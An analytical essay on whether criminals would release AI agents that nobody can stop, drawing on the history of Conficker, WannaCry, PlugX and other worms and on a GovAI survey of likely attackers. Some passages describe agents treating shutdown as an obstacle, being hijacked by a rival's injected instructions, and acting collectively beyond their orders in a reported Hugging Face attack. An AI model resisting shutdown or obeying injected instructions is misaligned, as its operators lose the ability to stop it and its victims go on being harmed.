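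Strict civil liability would deter criminals less than it would deter companies. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* describes the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals, so that developers would pay for any damage even if they had been careful. A criminal already hiding from the police has less reason to worry about paying damages than a company with assets does.

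### The cost of being unable to stop

Giving up control could also make the police try harder to catch the launcher. An agent that nobody can stop may keep finding victims long after its launcher would have stopped it, and every new attack gives investigators more evidence. Large incidents attract attention even when they are accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI Following AI*.

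More harm can also mean a longer sentence. American federal sentencing guidelines recommend more prison time for fraud as the victims' losses rise. In Britain, an unauthorised act on a computer that causes serious damage to the economy or the environment can bring up to 14 years in prison, and one that causes serious harm to human welfare or national security can bring a life sentence. In both cases, it is enough that the offender was reckless about the damage. Prosecutors would have a good argument that a launcher was reckless if the launcher released an agent knowing that nobody would be able to stop it.

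In the earlier example, releasing the agent brought the launcher $3,000 a month against an expected loss of $1,000. Suppose the agent does so much damage that a larger investigation doubles the chance of capture and a heavier sentence doubles the loss from capture. The expected loss rises to $4,000 a month, so the launcher would have done better to launch nothing. With light control, they could have shut the agent down when it first made the national news.

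A larger investigation doesn't always succeed. Microsoft offered the same $250,000 reward for the makers of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from 2008, and nobody collected it. But a launcher can't know in advance whether the investigation will fail, and can't make it any smaller after releasing the agent.

Launchers who gave up control would also have less to offer prosecutors if they were caught. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group LulzSec, began cooperating with the FBI almost as soon as it found him in 2011. He helped identify other hackers, and a judge sentenced him to the seven months he had already served. A launcher who has replaced human partners with an AI agent may have nobody to inform on. Their most valuable offer would be to shut the agent down, which they couldn't do after giving up control.

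## What past worms show about choice, accident and abandonment

Someone who launched an AI agent and couldn't shut it down would be in the same position as many people who have released worms. Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent as of April 2026, so worms are the nearest precedent.

The comparison between worms and AI agents fails in several places. A worm follows fixed rules, so it can't plan. It runs on its victims' machines at their expense, so it can last for years without any income, whereas an AI agent on a rented server would stop when its money ran out. An agent that survived could keep working towards its goal, but a worm without new orders may do little except spread. Many worms also had a command link, so they weren't ownerless. Worms are therefore better evidence about the people who release them than about what an AI agent would do after its release.

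### Who released worms, and why

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied 17 major worms that appeared between 1998 and 2023. Their list came from a researcher who included a worm if it hit a significant number of companies and a public source estimated the damage at more than $800 million. Halstead and Righetti suspect that the damage figures from before 2005 are at least ten times too high, so the list is a better guide to which worms became famous than to how much damage they did.

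Four of the 17 worms were clearly written to make money, and another two may have been. Halstead and Righetti couldn't establish a motive for five others, but they doubt it was money because they see no obvious way for those worms to have made any. The people who wrote the other six seem to have wanted to cause damage or prove their skill.

Three of the four worms with a clear financial motive needed people to do something after launch. A Russian criminal group used Storm Worm to build a botnet and charged for denial-of-service attacks. Conficker also built a botnet, and WannaCry's victims had to deal with its makers to get their files back. The fourth, Mimail, is closer to the exception, where the profit is made outside the agent. It attacked organisations that fight spam, and spammers may have paid for it. If so, they could have gained without the worm sending them anything, although some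 versions also stole credit card details.

SQL Slammer, by contrast, reached 90% of the computers it could infect within ten minutes and carried no malicious code beyond what it needed to spread. Nobody knows why its author released it, but the worm had no way to make money. The pattern fits the view that profit requires control, though 17 worms are a small sample and several of the motives are guesses.

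Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared between 1999 and 2004, and lone hackers released many of those. Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline to better defences, such as email filters and a change to Windows XP's update settings that raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. If they are right, lone hackers stopped releasing major worms because it became too hard, so the decline is weak evidence that they no longer wanted to.

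The record of organised criminals is better evidence of choice. Halstead and Righetti think that between 1998 and 2008 some criminal groups were very likely capable of launching highly destructive worms, but they found no case of a group releasing a worm it expected to cause destruction across a country or the world.

### Reasons for a criminal to hold back

Worms appeal to criminals financially mainly because they can reach more victims, which can mean more revenue. Halstead and Righetti list three reasons against using one. First, a worm that does widespread damage brings more international pressure on the police to find its author. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, after the attack caused a diplomatic dispute with the United States. Second, the worm may infect computers in a country that normally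 tolerates its author's crimes. Third, negotiating with many victims takes more work than negotiating with a few rich ones.

AI would mainly weaken the third reason. If each of WannaCry's 230,000 infected systems had belonged to a different victim, negotiating with each for five minutes would have taken more than 19,000 hours, almost ten years of full-time work for one person. An AI agent could hold those conversations cheaply, but the police and an angry home government would be just as interested in whoever launched the attack.

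A launcher could also tell an agent to spare computers in their own country. Conficker's author tried a simple version of that rule.

### Conficker

Conficker appeared on November 21, 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. Many people hadn't installed the fix, and the worm could spread without anyone clicking on anything. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard before running. Some analysts took this as a sign that the author had ties to Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking the law there. The second version, released in late December, dropped the check.

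The author controlled the worm through a changing list of web addresses. Each day, infected computers generated 250 addresses and checked them for orders. The author could register one and post instructions there, using encryption to prevent anyone else from giving orders the same way. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, and a coalition of companies and volunteers began registering the addresses first. The author then wrote a version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. In March 2009, two mistakes by the defenders let nearly a million machines upgrade to it.

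The author apparently rented out those machines the following month, and they downloaded a spam program and fake antivirus software that tried to scare people into paying for it. This addition removed itself on May 3, and nobody knows whether the author made any money from it. Any return was small for a worm that still infected between five and thirteen million computers a year after its release.

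*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises an explanation by the journalist Mark Bowden, who drew on an article in a restricted US government journal. Bowden wrote that most experts had come to believe Ukrainian criminals built Conficker as a platform for theft, and that it spread so much further than they wanted that it became "too hot to use". Halstead and Righetti accept this account.

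Rodney Joffe of the network company Neustar rejected the idea that fear of the police had kept the Conficker botnet dormant, according to The Register (2010). He argued that Conficker was no failure, since the infections were still causing enormous problems. But harming victims doesn't in itself earn a worm's author money. The Rendon Group thought the attention Conficker drew might have scared its author off, but also recorded theories that the author was waiting for a customer or had built the worm as a distraction.

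Another possible explanation is that the defenders blocked the web addresses. This probably accounts for most of the unused machines, because the older versions depended on those addresses. It doesn't fully explain why the author stopped using the newest version, which could receive updates without the addresses and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers in late 2009. Fear of attention is a plausible reason, though nobody has proved it.

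Conficker's author evidently valued control, because they rewrote the worm within months to keep it. But control didn't prevent the worm from becoming notorious. While the command link still worked, the author could have sent an update that stopped the worm from spreading, but instead released a second version that spread in more ways, including on USB drives. A command link protects the person who launches a worm only if they recognise the danger in time and are willing to give up some growth.

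### North Korea's better-paid thefts

WannaCry, apparently North Korea's work, took in about $250,000 according to Halstead and Righetti, though The Register had earlier counted $142,000. North Korea has made far more by choosing its victims. It stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of targeted theft. It sets one worm with a broken payment system against two of North Korea's most successful robberies, and it's unclear how much of the stolen money North Korea will be able to use. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who discovered a way to stop WannaCry, suspects from flaws in its code that it escaped by accident before its makers had finished it, which would partly explain its poor return.

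North Korea has not released a worm on that scale since, perhaps because it lacks the ability. It had less reason than most criminals to worry about the consequences, because it was already heavily sanctioned and had few computers exposed to the internet. Yet its largest known gains have come from picking a rich victim and then moving the money. A capable AI agent might pick such victims itself, but whoever launched it would lose much more if the agent kept $81 million than if it kept a $300 ransom.

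### How many people would launch one

Halstead and Righetti also tried to estimate who would release a worm that damages data if they could. They gave their own figures and surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey figures come from the second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, which had only four experts and 13 forecasters.

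| Type of attacker | Estimated number | Authors | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

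Each percentage is the chance that at least one attacker of that type would be willing to launch such a worm within a year. The 99% for hobbyists could therefore be right even if very few of them would do it. The formula for the risk of repeated contacts with an agent also applies here, with people in place of contacts. If a million hobbyists decide independently, the chance reaches 99% when only about one in 217,000 is willing. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their figures depend on the size of each group, and say it might have been better to estimate the number of attackers separately.

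If there are 500 organised teams, the same formula implies that about one in 12,000 would be willing on the authors' estimate of 4%, about one in 550 on the median expert's 60%, and about one in 220 on the median forecaster's 90%. So even the highest estimate is compatible with almost every team refusing.

Halstead and Righetti give a low figure for teams because criminal groups have strong reasons not to launch such worms and are not known to have done so. They have low confidence in this figure, and the teams include terrorist groups and industrial spies as well as ordinary criminals. The survey asked about willingness for any reason, including politics and showing off, so none of these figures measures how many people would launch one for money. The survey also didn't ask whether people would give up control, and someone willing to launch a destructive worm could still want a way to command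 it.

The sample of four experts is also too small to settle the disagreement, because one person's answer can move the median a long way. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, and the respondents couldn't discuss their answers with each other. The hobbyist estimate is the most secure, mainly because at least one of a million people is likely to be willing.

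That estimate has become more important since the survey. Halstead and Righetti thought the main obstacle to a major worm was finding a flaw in widely used software and turning it into an attack that needs no action by the victim. AI models were weak at turning flaws into such attacks at the time of the survey, but became much better at it in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If such models become available without safeguards, many more people could launch a worm, including some who don't expect to make money from it.

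### What criminals lose or leave running

A third view is that people's mistakes matter more than their choices about what to launch, because a criminal can end up with an ownerless agent without wanting one. Releasing an agent deliberately requires an unusual motive, but a criminal may lose control of one just by forgetting a password, having a server seized or being arrested.

Suppose criminals launch n agents a month and intend to control all of them, but lose control of a share q. If each lost agent keeps running for T months on average, the number running at any time will settle at about

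n × q × T

If people launched 1,000 controlled agents a month and lost control of 2% of them, and the lost agents kept running for an average of 12 months, there would be about 240 uncontrolled agents at any time. One deliberate release a month would add only 12 if those agents lasted equally long. These numbers are invented, but they show how, if controlled agents became common, even a low rate of accidents could produce more uncontrolled agents than deliberate release.

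An AI agent can also escape its operator's control in ways a worm can't. It might pursue a goal slightly different from the one its operator intended, and treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle. A rival could trick it into accepting new instructions and lock the operator out. Or a group of agents could together do something none of them was told to do, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

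Light control makes some of these losses harder to notice. Someone who checks an agent once a week can go several days without knowing they have lost it, and an unused password may stop working long before anyone needs it.

The PlugX worm shows how many infected machines an operator can leave behind. In 2020, a group of Chinese state-linked hackers gave the existing PlugX spying program the ability to spread by itself, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. The worm spread by copying itself onto USB drives, and SecurityWeek reported that its operators probably abandoned their server because it could no longer manage all the infected machines.

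The abandoned copies kept trying to contact that server. In September 2023 researchers at the security company Sekoia acquired its internet address for $7. Over the next six months they received requests from about 2.5 million different addresses, and between 90,000 and 100,000 were still making contact each day, according to Security Affairs. The first figure may overstate the number of machines, because one machine can use several addresses over time. Aimé and Meslay (2024) pointed out in *Unplugging PlugX* that the botnet could be considered dead, but anyone who took over the server's address could send commands to the infected machines.

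PlugX was abandoned but not quite ownerless in the sense used here, because whoever picked up the command link could still use it. If the person who launched an AI agent stops paying for its server or web address, a stranger could likewise take it over, and might collect its earnings or give it a new task. PlugX's operators were spies, so the case is weak evidence about how criminals weigh money against risk, but criminals can lose track of their software for the same practical reasons.

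Defenders can also cause an operator to lose control. According to The Rendon Group, members of the coalition against the Conficker worm thought their greatest success was keeping the worm's author from commanding it, and their greatest failure was leaving millions of computers infected. According to Bekker, about 500,000 machines were still vulnerable to Conficker's control a decade later. Cutting a worm off from its author usually helps because the worm then receives no orders to attack, but cutting off an AI agent might only remove the one person who could have told it to stop.

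Operators who lose control of a botnet sometimes regain it. Srizbi, a botnet that sent a large share of the world's spam, lost its control servers in late 2008. The security company FireEye registered the web addresses that the infected computers would try next, but could afford to keep registering them for only about two weeks, and the operators then regained control. The operators of a lost AI agent might also regain control, unless the agent had stopped accepting their instructions.

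### Why careful criminals might still lose them

A criminal could guard against accidents by making an agent shut down after a week without contact from its owner. But then any server outage that lasted a week would also stop the income. When the Phorpiex botnet's command servers went quiet for two months in 2021, its clipper kept stealing. At that year's average rate, an automatic shutdown would have cost the operators around $80,000. Criminals who want a steady income therefore have a reason to build software that keeps working when they lose contact with it.

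A launcher may also choose to walk away from an agent they could still stop. In the earlier examples, though, capture costs the launcher $500,000, each contact carries a 0.1% chance of exposure, and an agent left running carries a 0.2% chance of capture each month. Sending a final shutdown command would have an expected cost of $500, compared with $1,000 for each month the agent is left running, so the launcher should shut it down.

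Now suppose the launcher suspects that the police are watching the server and thinks one more login carries a 5% chance of exposure. Sending the final command would have an expected cost of $25,000, as much as leaving the agent alone for 25 months. A launcher in that position might never log in again, even though the agent was no longer useful and was still harming people. The launcher would count that harm only if it made the police look harder.

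The main weakness of this view is its assumption that abandoned agents would survive. Conficker and PlugX lasted because their victims unknowingly supplied the computers. An abandoned AI agent would have to find money or machines for itself and need far more computing power than a worm. Many might stop within days, which would make T, and so the number running at any time, very small. An agent that had been sending its surplus to its launcher might last longer, because it would already be covering its costs.

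This view accepts much of the argument that profit depends on control. Conficker's author lost the command link and, with it, most of the botnet's value. PlugX's operators gained nothing from the machines that kept contacting an abandoned server. Criminals who want money would try to avoid such losses, for example by keeping spare passwords or limiting how far an agent can spread. They would accept some risk of losing control of an agent, but only to profit from running it.

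Accidents could still be common even if criminals rarely want agents that nobody controls. If control is what makes criminal agents profitable, criminals will launch more agents that they mean to control, so there will be more agents they could lose control of.
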